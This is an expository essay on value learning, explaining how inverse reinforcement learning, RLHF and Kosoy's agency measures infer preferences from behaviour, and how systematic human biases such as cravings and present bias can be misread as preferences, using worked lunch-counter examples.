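# Systematic human errors that value learners misread as preferences

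## How preferences are inferred from choices

A value learner is an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from behaviour or feedback. Navigation apps, recommender systems and chatbot training all use some form of value learner, because people can rarely describe what they want in enough detail for a machine to act on it, while records of what they do are plentiful. But people do not always do what they want. They eat what is in front of them, put off work they care about, act on false information, and answer differently when someone rewords the question. Psychologists have catalogued these errors because they are so regular, and a value learner that ignores them will record some of them as preferences.

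Most of the technical work is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, such as one point for winning a game of chess, and the algorithm learns by trial and error how to obtain it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the field to a 2000 paper by the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had developed much the same methods in the 1980s. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, whose engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

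A value learner infers a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the person prefers it. Reward is the same quantity counted step by step. The designer first assumes a model of how preferences produce choices, then uses that model in reverse to infer preferences from observed choices.

### The softmax model

The simplest assumption would be that people always take the best option. It fails at once, since a person who chose the doughnut on Monday and the salad on Tuesday, from the same menu, would contradict it. So designers nearly always assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The standard form is the softmax model, also called the Boltzmann model:

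$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha\, EU(b)}}$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter $\alpha$ (many papers write it β) sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\alpha = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they come closer to picking the best option every time. At values in between, people often pick the slightly worse of two nearly equal options but seldom pick one that is much worse.

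Bayes' rule turns the model around:

$$P(U \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid U)\, P(U)$$

The prior, $P(U)$, is the probability the learner gives to a utility function $U$ before seeing any behaviour. $P(\text{choices} \mid U)$ is the softmax probability of all the person's choices if $U$ were their utility function. The product of the two, rescaled to sum to one over all candidate utility functions, is the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the person's choices. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses these two formulas with a uniform prior over rewards.

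Chatbot developers use the same model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward function to those choices using the two-option case of the softmax formula. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls softmax the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning generally.

Choices only partly determine a utility function. Adding the same amount to the utility of every option doesn't change the choice probabilities, so choices reveal only differences in utility. Pitis points out that because $\alpha$ multiplies utility everywhere in the formula, choices identify only the product of the two. A careful person with mild preferences can behave identically to a careless person with strong ones. Choices alone therefore can't determine $\alpha$, and in most current Bayesian methods the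 designer sets it by hand, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The softmax formula also doesn't specify what the randomness represents, and it gives the same probabilities under two different interpretations. Economists tend to attribute the randomness to information the observer lacks. In their view, the person always chooses the best option, but unrecorded moods and circumstances change which option that is, so the occasional salad is not a mistake. According to Rawat and Rust, the first Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, treated the randomness as error.

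### A doughnut on two days out of three

Suppose an office worker buys lunch at a counter that sells doughnuts and salads, and takes the doughnut on two of every three days. Write $\Delta$ for the utility of the doughnut minus the utility of the salad. Under softmax the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{doughnut})}{P(\text{salad})} = e^{\alpha\Delta} = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha} \approx \frac{0.69}{\alpha}.$$

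With $\alpha = 1$, the learner infers that the doughnut is worth 0.69 more than the salad.

Observing more lunches makes the inference more certain. Under a prior in which every long-run frequency of choosing the doughnut is equally likely, the posterior probability that the worker prefers the doughnut is 69 per cent after three lunches, two of them doughnuts. After thirty lunches in the same proportion, it is 96 per cent. After three hundred, the probability that the worker prefers salad is below one in ten million.

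If the worker does like doughnuts better and occasionally takes a salad through inattention, that is the right answer. Random slips do little harm here because they go in no particular direction, so the worker still chooses the better option most of the time. The slips make the inference less precise when the record is short, but they average out as it grows.

But suppose the worker would, on reflection, rather eat the salad, and the smell of fresh doughnuts at the counter pulls the choice towards the doughnut with the same strength, $b$, every day. The worker now chooses as if the difference in value were $\Delta + b$. With $\alpha = 1$, a salad that is worth 0.5 more and a pull of 1.19 towards the doughnut produce the same two-in-three record as a real liking for doughnuts of 0.69 and no pull. Even three million lunches would give a precise estimate only of the sum, not of $\Delta$ or $b$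 separately. A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann shows more generally that behaviour alone does not separate what people want from the errors they make. In this example, the inferred liking of 0.69 is a *spurious value*, a preference that a learner attributes to a person although the behaviour came from an error.

Adjusting $\alpha$ does not help. A designer who suspects that people err a great deal might lower it to 0.5, but the learner would then estimate the doughnut's advantage at 1.39, twice as much as before. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that assuming the wrong level of randomness amounts to rescaling the reward, which makes the inferred preferences stronger or weaker but never reverses them.

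Letting the learner estimate how noisy a person's choices are doesn't help much. Steinhardt and Evans tried this on a simulated person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it to the last day. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, since she gains nothing by waiting. After she had waited six days, the softmax learner assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she then finished, the learner could explain it only as very noisy behaviour throughout, and its estimate of how much the paper mattered to her returned to roughly where it had been before the first day. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

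A spurious value often predicts behavior well, which makes it hard to detect. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A learner that models this person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. The office worker's spurious value is even harder to detect, because it predicts every future lunch at the same counter as well as the truth does. The difference would appear only when somebody acted on the inferred value, for instance by replacing the salads with more doughnuts.

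### Three treatments of error

Everything so far belongs to the *noise-based treatment*, in which people choose better options more often and all departures are random. It is appealing because one number covers every kind of mistake, and for real slips that is enough. But it is an odd model of human limitations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a person who followed the softmax formula exactly would have to know the value of every option perfectly and only then choose with some randomness. The formula also counts near-duplicates as separate options, a weakness that Pitis discusses at length. If the menu offers the salad and two almost identical doughnuts, someone who is indifferent between doughnuts and salad will take the salad half the time and each doughnut a quarter of the time. Although this person has made no mistake, the softmax learner will wrongly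 infer that they value the salad $(\ln 2)/\alpha$ more than either doughnut.

A newer variant keeps the formula but lets $\alpha$ differ from one choice to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each annotator's verdict is to reflect a bias, and lowers $\alpha$ for the suspect verdicts so they count less. This could reverse the result in the lunch example. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on doughnut days and $\alpha = 1$ on salad days, the learner would infer from the same record that the salad is preferred. However, the correction depends entirely on which days the language model marks as suspect. If it marked the salad days instead, the learner would be more wrong than before.

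The *agency-based treatment* looks for the simple utility function that a person's behaviour pursues most competently. It assumes that people are limited agents who often fail to get what they want, so failing to get something need not mean they are indifferent to it. It also considers the person's policy, the full rule by which an agent picks an action in every situation, rather than a single lunchtime choice. An office worker who walks the long way round to avoid the bakery, and packs a salad the night before whenever there is time, has some skill at getting salads that the two-in-three record doesn't show. The utility function must be simple because otherwise one that rewarded exactly what the person does, mistakes included, would make everybody perfectly competent. Turning this idea into a formal measure takes some work, and an obvious weakness is that some people are very good at getting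 things they wish they did not want.

In the *explicit-bias treatment*, the designer writes a particular error into the decision process and infers preferences around it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for overweighting whatever is near in time. Their learner computes a joint posterior over what a person values, what the person believes, and how strongly the person discounts the future. When they gave it a simulated person who went to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three, it inferred that a preference for the vegetarian café was somewhat more likely. However, the designer has to pick the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who writes through the night. Building in short-sightedness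 may lead the learner to infer falsely that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

All three depend on a model of the human that is certainly wrong in some respects, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the usual models, including softmax, are all far simpler than the real relation between preference and behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which includes experiments on simulated biases and real human demonstrations, reports more hopefully that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward if the human model meets certain conditions. The two findings are compatible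 because the first describes errors that are possible, while the second assumes favourable conditions. The more hopeful result doesn't help much with the doughnut example, because a softmax model that omits the pull entirely is not nearly correct.

### What makes a choice an error

Calling the doughnut a mistake requires a standard other than the choice itself. The usual standard is the *reflective preference*, which is what a person would choose with accurate information and after reflection. Evans draws a related distinction between actual and informed preferences in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. Horter and colleagues also aim at something close to reflective preferences, the preferences that annotators would express without the bias.

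Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, but some behaviour is evidence about it. The office worker may say that evening, and again a week later, that the salad would have been better. If the canteen takes orders a day ahead, when the worker can't smell the doughnuts, the worker may order salad nearly every time. And if the worker has badly underestimated how much sugar is in a doughnut, the canteen can print the figure on the counter to see whether the choice changes. Unlike the record of lunches alone, such evidence shows a learner how the worker judges or makes the choice when the suspected cause of error is absent. It is not decisive, since people say they regret doughnuts partly because regret sounds respectable, and the person who orders a day ahead may be the one in error, having forgotten how good a fresh doughnut is.

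Some errors can be identified by checking people's answers against a correct one. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. One of the two datasets that Horter and colleagues use consists of questions that, like this one but unlike a choice of lunch, have a correct answer.

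The alignment researcher Christiano doubts that anyone could write a model of human error that lets a machine separate a person's mistakes from their preferences. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and argues that even then nobody knows how to extract what the human wants. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their mistakes too. The learner needs the error model to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes, "it's the main affair." He expects such a model to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, and is not sure that the question of what a "perfect" human would do has a good answer.

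How much this doubt matters depends on the error. A smoker who wants to quit, or a person who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, will usually agree afterwards that something went wrong. It is harder to tell whether loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is an error. Someone who refuses to sell a mug for twice what they would have paid for it may be making a mistake, or may simply dislike losing things, in which case that dislike is a real downside of selling. With framing, where people choose differently because of the wording although the outcomes are the same, it is unclear which choice to correct. Reflection may not settle this, because people also have to reflect in some wording and may reach a different conclusion in each. Horter and colleagues list both loss aversion and framing among the biases that can obscure a true preference,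 but for framing, at least, this assumes that the person had a single preference before being asked.

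## Inferring a utility function from a measure of agency

To use the agency-based treatment, a designer needs a numerical score for how competently a person's behaviour pursues each candidate utility function, and a penalty for candidates that merely copy the behaviour. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formula that supplies both, called the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM (Kosoy, 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*).

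Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI gives every computable world a prior probability, higher for worlds that a shorter program can simulate. It updates those probabilities on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a definition of perfect agency because it specifies the best policy for a given utility function. ADAM reverses this by starting with a policy and searching for a utility function and a prior under which that policy would count as skilled.

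### The formula

For a policy $\pi$,

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\; E_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\, E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\right)$$

$U$ is a candidate utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every infinite sequence of observations and actions. $M$ is a universal programming language (strictly, a universal Turing machine) that determines the prior $\zeta_M$, under which worlds with shorter descriptions in $M$ are more probable. Choosing $M$ therefore means choosing the agent's initial beliefs. $E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following the policy $\pi$ under that prior. $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object, so $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces both $U$ and $M$.

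Each pair of $U$ and $M$ gives $\pi$ an expected utility. The pair's score is the length of the shortest program for any policy that would get at least that much, minus the number of bits it takes to write down $U$ and $M$. ADAM is the highest score that any pair reaches.

Program length indicates how much skill it takes to obtain a given amount of $U$. If a twenty-bit program would obtain as much as a person does, the person needed no skill. If every program that does as well is very long, the person must be doing something difficult. Subtracting the length of the utility function rules out utility functions that merely copy the behaviour. If a person's whole policy takes a million bits to write down, a utility function that rewards following it also takes about a million bits, since it has to contain the policy, and the two terms cancel.

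In the previous section's lunch counter example, ADAM gives a score near zero to a utility function that values salads. A program that always takes the salad would get more salads than the office worker does, and it is about as short as the utility function. The same goes for doughnuts. A goal scores high only if it is short to state and hard to achieve. Staying healthy for forty years might score high, because it involves cooking, judging symptoms, and fitting exercise around a job, and a program that managed all this as well as the worker would be long.

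Kosoy lists a few easily checked properties of the score. AIXI's score is infinite. A policy that a computer can run scores at most roughly its length, so the score can be read as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the language that defines $K$ changes the score by at most a constant. An older measure by Shane Legg and Hutter lacks this last property. It also requires the researcher to fix the reward in advance, so it can't be used to find out what somebody wants.

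For value learning, Kosoy first simplifies by assuming that the learner knows the person's prior $\zeta$. (Inferring prior and utility together adds an ambiguity of its own, which belongs with false beliefs.) The formula becomes

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_{U}\left(\min_{\pi':\; E_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\,\ge\, E_{\zeta\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U)\right)$$

and the inferred utility functions are those that reach the maximum or come close to it. For a rock, Kosoy expects no stable answer. The hope is that the answer becomes stable as the policy becomes more agentic.

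### Red fruit and the PreDCA protocol

A proposal called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses an earlier version of the measure. PreDCA describes an AI that helps its user without being told what the user wants. The AI works out which agents could have prevented it from existing, identifies the user among them, infers the user's utility function, and maximises that function. It uses only what the user did before the AI started up, so it gains nothing by changing the user's tastes afterwards. Kosoy later renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation. Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals considerably better than that agent can.

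PreDCA measures competence by a share instead of a length. Draw a policy $\pi'$ at random from a distribution $\xi$ that makes simple policies more likely, and ask how often it does at least as well as the person. The probability of a utility function is then

$$P(U \mid \pi) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\left[U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\right]}$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the utility that $\pi$ achieves. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into a score in bits. A person whom only one random policy in 1,024 can match earns a credit of 10 bits, from which the learner subtracts $K(U)$.

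The two versions are closely related. A policy with a $k$-bit program has a weight of about $2^{-k}$ in $\xi$, so if the shortest policy that matches the person is $k$ bits long, the share is at least about $2^{-k}$ and the credit is at most about $k$ bits. ADAM would give the full $k$ bits. Kosoy lists as an open problem whether the two measures always agree up to a constant.

*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) describes Alice taking an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large and varied basket. A utility function that rewards taking those four things in that order fits her choices perfectly, but one that rewards taking red things fits just as well and is much simpler.

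As an invented example, suppose the basket holds sixteen kinds of produce, four of them red, with plenty of each, and for now all policies count equally instead of simple ones being favoured. A random policy takes four red things one time in 256, so "red things" gains 8 bits. If the idea of redness takes 5 bits to write down, the score is 3. The exact list gains 16 bits, because only one random policy in 65,536 reproduces it, but naming four items out of sixteen kinds also takes 16 bits, so the score is 0. After twenty red items, "red things" would score 35 and the list would still score 0, because the list gets longer with every item Alice takes while "red things" still takes 5 bits to write down.

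### Kosoy's account of irrationality

Kosoy is unconvinced by the common objection that behavioural economics shows humans have no utility function to find. She suspects that much of the research would not replicate, but her main argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it, unless the error is too small to be worth the effort. So she regards the irrationality as some combination of three things, none of which is a fact about preferences. The first is limited information or computing power, as when a chess player misses a mate in nine. The second is error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, which would include a beginner's misjudgements if they shrink towards zero with experience. The third is random noise, or some other effect that is not part of the person's cognitive algorithm.

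This is a stronger version of the previous section's reflective standard, because the sign of an error is a change in behaviour, not just in opinion. It depends on whether people correct their errors when others point them out, and the evidence on that varies from one bias to another. The office worker is a difficult case because they may know how the smell of doughnuts affects them and still buy one. Kosoy could treat the smell as an effect outside the cognitive algorithm, but then somebody has to decide where the algorithm ends, and the record of lunches doesn't contain that information.

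Kosoy's second argument is that asking whether an AI is aligned, or which AI to build, already assumes that people have values and choose by them. That assumption may be only approximately true, but she compares it to the centre of mass of the sun, a concept astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She allows that the theory may need extending to cover preferences that shift over time, such as those in hyperbolic discounting. The sun comparison is a fair defence of looking for a utility function, but it doesn't help us choose between two that fit a person about equally well, one that includes the doughnuts and one that doesn't.

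### Whether biases are too complex to pass for values

Soto argues that the method should choose correctly because the penalty on description length should eliminate utility functions that include a person's shortcomings and biases. He describes such a function as "allegedly more complex" than one that expresses only the person's values. If so, nobody would need to build in a list of biases, which would be a large advantage over the explicit-bias treatment.

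The claim is half right. A utility function with a bias written into it does take more bits to describe, but it also fits the behaviour better, and the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose the bias takes $c$ extra bits to describe and accounts for $n$ more choices, each between two options. Under plain counting of policies, each of these choices halves the share of policies that do as well as the person. Together they add $n$ bits of credit, so the biased utility function scores higher once $n$ is clearly larger than $c$. A regular bias takes few bits to describe, and those bits are counted only once, while $n$ grows every time the person gives in to the bias.

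The office worker has doughnuts at two of every three lunches. Over thirty lunches, 98 per cent of randomly chosen policies would get at least ten salads, so the measure gives practically no support to a utility function that values salads. A colleague with more self-control is a fairer test. Over a hundred lunches, this colleague takes ninety salads and ten doughnuts. The doughnuts are always on days when the canteen bakes, and on reflection the colleague would rather have had salad on those days too.

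A utility function that gives a point for every salad scores 56 bits, since about one policy in $2^{56}$ gets ninety or more points. One that gives the point for a doughnut on baking days and a salad on all others scores the full 100 bits, because only one of the $2^{100}$ policies does as well as the colleague. The gain is 44 bits for ten lapses, well over one bit each, because the simpler utility function doesn't specify which ten days they fell on. If the exception takes 20 bits to write down, the learner infers that the colleague values doughnuts on baking days. Another hundred lunches would roughly double the gain, but the exception would still take 20 bits to write down.

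If the ten doughnuts instead fall on scattered days, through inattention, a utility function that accounts for them has to list the days. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten days out of a hundred, so the list adds 44 bits to the description. That is as many bits as the function gains by accounting for the lapses, and stating that there are exceptions adds a few more. The learner therefore does better to treat the lapses as slips. So under plain counting, the penalty on description length discards the random errors, which the softmax model could already handle, and keeps the systematic ones as values. Soto's argument works only if the penalty does the reverse.

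Plain counting has a worse problem when the record of choices is long. Describing someone's entire brain takes a large but fixed number of bits, while the record can grow without limit. Eventually the utility function "do exactly what this person would do" scores higher than every candidate that leaves a steady fraction of the choices unexplained, and the learner concludes that the person has never made a mistake.

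### Weighting policies by simplicity

PreDCA avoids this by drawing its random policies from $\xi$, in which simple policies are more likely. The colleague's behaviour at the counter is simple. If "always salad" takes 20 bits as a program and "salad, but a doughnut on baking days" takes 40, a random draw from $\xi$ produces the second policy about once in $2^{40}$ tries, no matter how many lunches go by. Credit therefore can't exceed about 40 bits, and the utility function takes about as many bits to write because it contains almost the same text.

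| Utility function | Length | Credit, plain counting | Score | Credit, weighted by simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A point for every salad | 20 | 56 | 36 | about 20 | about 0 |
| The same, but for a doughnut on baking days | 40 | 100 | 60 | about 40 | about 0 |

*Bits, over one hundred lunches. The lengths are illustrative.*

Simplicity weighting therefore removes the advantage of repetition. If a bias is a simple rule, adding it to the utility function as an exception raises the score about as much as the extra description length lowers it, so the two utility functions tie. That is better than a confident wrong answer, but it isn't what Soto hoped for. The choice of programming language then decides the result, since changing the language can shift description lengths by a constant that may easily exceed the few bits separating the two scores.

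Even the tie assumes that the rest of the behaviour is simple. Suppose the colleague is also an excellent cook who works hard at eating well. Because of the doughnuts, a less skilled cook who never eats them may end up just as healthy, and the program for that cook could be 500 bits shorter. Under "be healthy", the colleague then loses 500 bits of credit for real skills, because the shorter program does equally well. Making an exception for baking days restores the full credit and adds 20 bits to the description of the utility function. Lapses make people look less competent at getting what they want, so a learner that rewards competence will tend to misread the lapses as preferences. The effect is larger if giving in also takes skill.

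The reflective preference may also be the more complex of the two. Suppose one utility function values certain pleasant chemical states in people's brains, and another values happiness as people would define it after much thought. An average person's behavior today probably serves both about equally well, but the second takes far more bits to specify, so the learner would infer the first. Soto assumed that values are simple and that errors add complexity to them, but in this example the values themselves are complex.

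Soto is less confident in a companion post, *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. He worries that human biases may be too many and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate what people agree they value from the quirks of their civilisation. He adds that getting this right matters a great deal because the AI would maximise whatever it had inferred.

### A toy model without computing limits

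A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that some very capable agents would have a low ADAM score, a difficulty that applies to ADAM as a whole. Suppose a program searches through possible plans for an extremely long time and then follows whichever is best for $U$. It needs a search procedure of some fixed length $C$, a statement of $U$, and a few bits to say how long to search, because fast-growing functions can name astronomical numbers briefly. The program would pursue $U$ extremely well, but its score would be low because its total length is only slightly more than $C + K(U)$.

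The commenter was thinking of near-ideal agents and offered the argument as a heuristic, not a proof. The consequence seems worse for people, because the search program would outdo any human at nearly any goal. The shortest policy that matches a person's performance is therefore never much longer than $C + K(U)$, and subtracting $K(U)$ leaves a score not much above $C$ for any utility function. A person's lifelong skill at pursuing one goal and slight ability at another could both score close to $C$.

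Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the problem, and that this is why she expects the version without computing limits to be only a toy model. A realistic version would replace $K$ with a measure of complexity that includes running time. The search program would then count as very complex, and people would get credit for what they achieve with the brains they have. This would also bring the first part of her account of irrationality into the mathematics, since the current formula for $g$ contains nothing that represents a limit on thinking. The missed mate in nine might then be recognized as a mistake caused by such a limit. It is harder to see how including running time would help with the baking days, since resisting a doughnut takes little computation.

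### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't separate wants from errors. They describe a human as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy. To make the inference as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows $\pi$ completely and could predict every action in every situation.

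Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, they let $p$ be the planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does. They combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much an AI could lose by not knowing the person's reward function. Whatever policy the AI adopts, there is a reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function, and the person's behaviour can't rule that reward function out.

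Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to favour simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, just by running $p$ on $R$, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly longer than the policy:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
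- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- the previous pair with both signs reversed, so that the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the reward penalises what $\pi$ does.

Under the first explanation, the office worker has no preferences. Under the second, the worker always chose the lunch they most wanted, and under the third, they always chose the one they least wanted. All three are among the shortest explanations of the worker's behaviour.

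Even if $(p, R)$ describes the worker accurately, reversing both signs gives a pair, $(-p, -R)$, that produces the same behaviour. Here $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. The reversed pair is longer by only the few bits needed for two minus signs, so a simplicity prior can't distinguish between someone who mostly gets what they want and someone who wants the opposite and mostly fails to get it.

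Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that describing a bias takes a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how strong this effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also think that judgements about rationality contain information that the policy doesn't. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, in which common choices between gambles violate expected utility theory, the subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the reasonable pair includes the judgements of a particular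 culture or moment, its description must be longer than that of the policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is impossible. People attribute desires and mistakes to each other all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions and proposes looking for a minimal set.

### Kosoy's reply and the uniqueness conjecture

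Kosoy reads the theorem as a claim that a utility function cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, and she argues that it can. Her measure, ADAM, does not allow the planner to be chosen freely. It scores behaviour only on how well it achieves a utility function, which rules out the interpretation that a person wants $R$ but acts to minimise it.

This rules out the absurd pairs. If the reward is zero for everything, all policies do equally well, including the shortest, so the credit is almost nothing. The reward for doing what $\pi$ does takes as long to describe as $\pi$, so the two terms cancel, as before. Under $-R$, a person who is any good at pursuing $R$ does terribly, so nearly any policy does at least as well and the score falls below zero.

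But ADAM escapes the theorem by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, which their behaviour alone doesn't establish. This looks like one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, and it is a sensible one, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The assumption rules out people who act against their own preferences across the board. It helps little with the colleague and the baking days, because a person who is good at getting salads and a person who is good at getting salads with ten exceptions are both competent.

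Kosoy also intends "behaviour" to cover more than external actions. In a later form of the theory, an agent has external actions and observations, and also an internal interface through which it runs computations and reads the results. She speculates that a version of ADAM for such agents would treat part of a person's inner life as actions and observations. The colleague's thought on the way back to the office, that the salad would have been better, would then be part of the policy, and a utility function might have to account for it as well as for the doughnut. This is probably the most promising way for an agency measure to discount a regular error, though nobody has yet worked it out.

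A separate question is whether the best-scoring utility function is unique. Kosoy posed it for the easiest case, a perfectly rational agent. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, then the two are locally equivalent, meaning that around any given history each is a rescaled copy of the other, $u = \alpha v + \beta$ with $\alpha$ positive. The conjecture is false as first stated. Given any utility function, one can choose an action that the ideal policy never takes and set the utility of everything that follows it to zero. The policy remains ideal, but the original and modified utility functions rank the outcomes of that action differently. An agent's behavior therefore gives no evidence of how it compares outcomes it always avoids, such as drowning and seasickness for someone who never goes to sea.

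One of several repairs Kosoy suggested was to let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions. A commenter produced a counterexample to this as well. Let the agent see one of two signals at each step, and let $k$ be the number of times it sees the first signal before it first sees the second. The utility functions $1 - 2^{-k}$ and $1 - 3^{-k}$ both reward a longer run of the first signal, and under plausible assumptions about the prior the same policy is ideal for both. But with each additional step in the run, the gap between the utility and its upper limit of 1 shrinks by half in the first function and by two thirds in the second, so no single rescaling turns one into the other near an unbroken run. The policy in this example is very simple and so has little agency by Kosoy's measure. The commenter suspects that highly agentic examples exist but found one hard to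 construct.

Kosoy's other repairs remain possible. The learner could compare utility functions only along the path that the agent follows, though she doubts that this is enough for superimitation, since a helper that acts better than the person will leave that path. The theory could instead require the policy to be ideal even in situations that the agent would never reach, but it is unclear how to extend that requirement to imperfect agents. She also mentions restricting utility to what she calls instrumental reward functions.

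Kosoy acknowledges that the utility function can presumably be recovered accurately only as agency goes to infinity, where the person already acts ideally and needs no help. For anyone with finite agency, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel whatever the AI gains by pursuing it better. She proposes giving the AI some other advantage, such as faster hardware or computations that the person couldn't run. That would make the AI better at pursuing the inferred utility function, but any systematic errors misread as preferences would still be part of it.

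Kosoy's research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, describes superimitation as one candidate alignment protocol. Kosoy's funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of current work: how learning algorithms exploit the way the world is built out of parts, agents that reason about their own computations, and situations with several agents. ADAM is not among them, although the first area could contribute to a complexity measure that counts running time, and the internal interface comes from the second.

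### A measure built on noise

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of a person's choices. One assumes that the person chooses at random, and the other assumes softmax choice with respect to some utility function, with the rationality parameter $\alpha$ set to whatever value predicts best. The person's goal-directedness towards that utility function is how much better the second prediction is than the first. Researchers can estimate MEG for small environments, unlike description length, which no algorithm can compute in general.

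Predicting the office worker's lunch as a random choice between doughnut and salad gives 1 bit of surprise per lunch, while the best softmax prediction, a doughnut with probability two thirds, gives an average of 0.92. The worker's MEG score for pursuing doughnuts is therefore 0.08 bits per lunch. Somebody who took the doughnut every day would have a MEG score of 1 bit per lunch, the maximum for a choice between two options, but an ADAM score close to zero, because a trivial program would do the same. MEG is higher for more predictable behaviour, and a regular bias makes people more predictable. MEG also has no penalty for complicated utility functions, so if a researcher lets the candidate functions include baking days, the colleague's ten doughnuts raise the score.

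## Present bias: the doughnut shop on the way to the café

The office worker's pull towards doughnuts was equally strong every day, so a value learner could not distinguish it from a liking, however many lunches it observed. Present bias depends on timing, because people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Someone may prefer one lunch when both are a day away and the other when standing in front of it, so a value learner can check whether the person's choice changes as lunch gets closer.

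### Two ways of discounting

Most models of choice over time assume that people discount rewards, valuing them less the later they come. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Moving two rewards a month closer then scales both up by the same factor, so the person never changes their mind just because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other form of discounting has this property.

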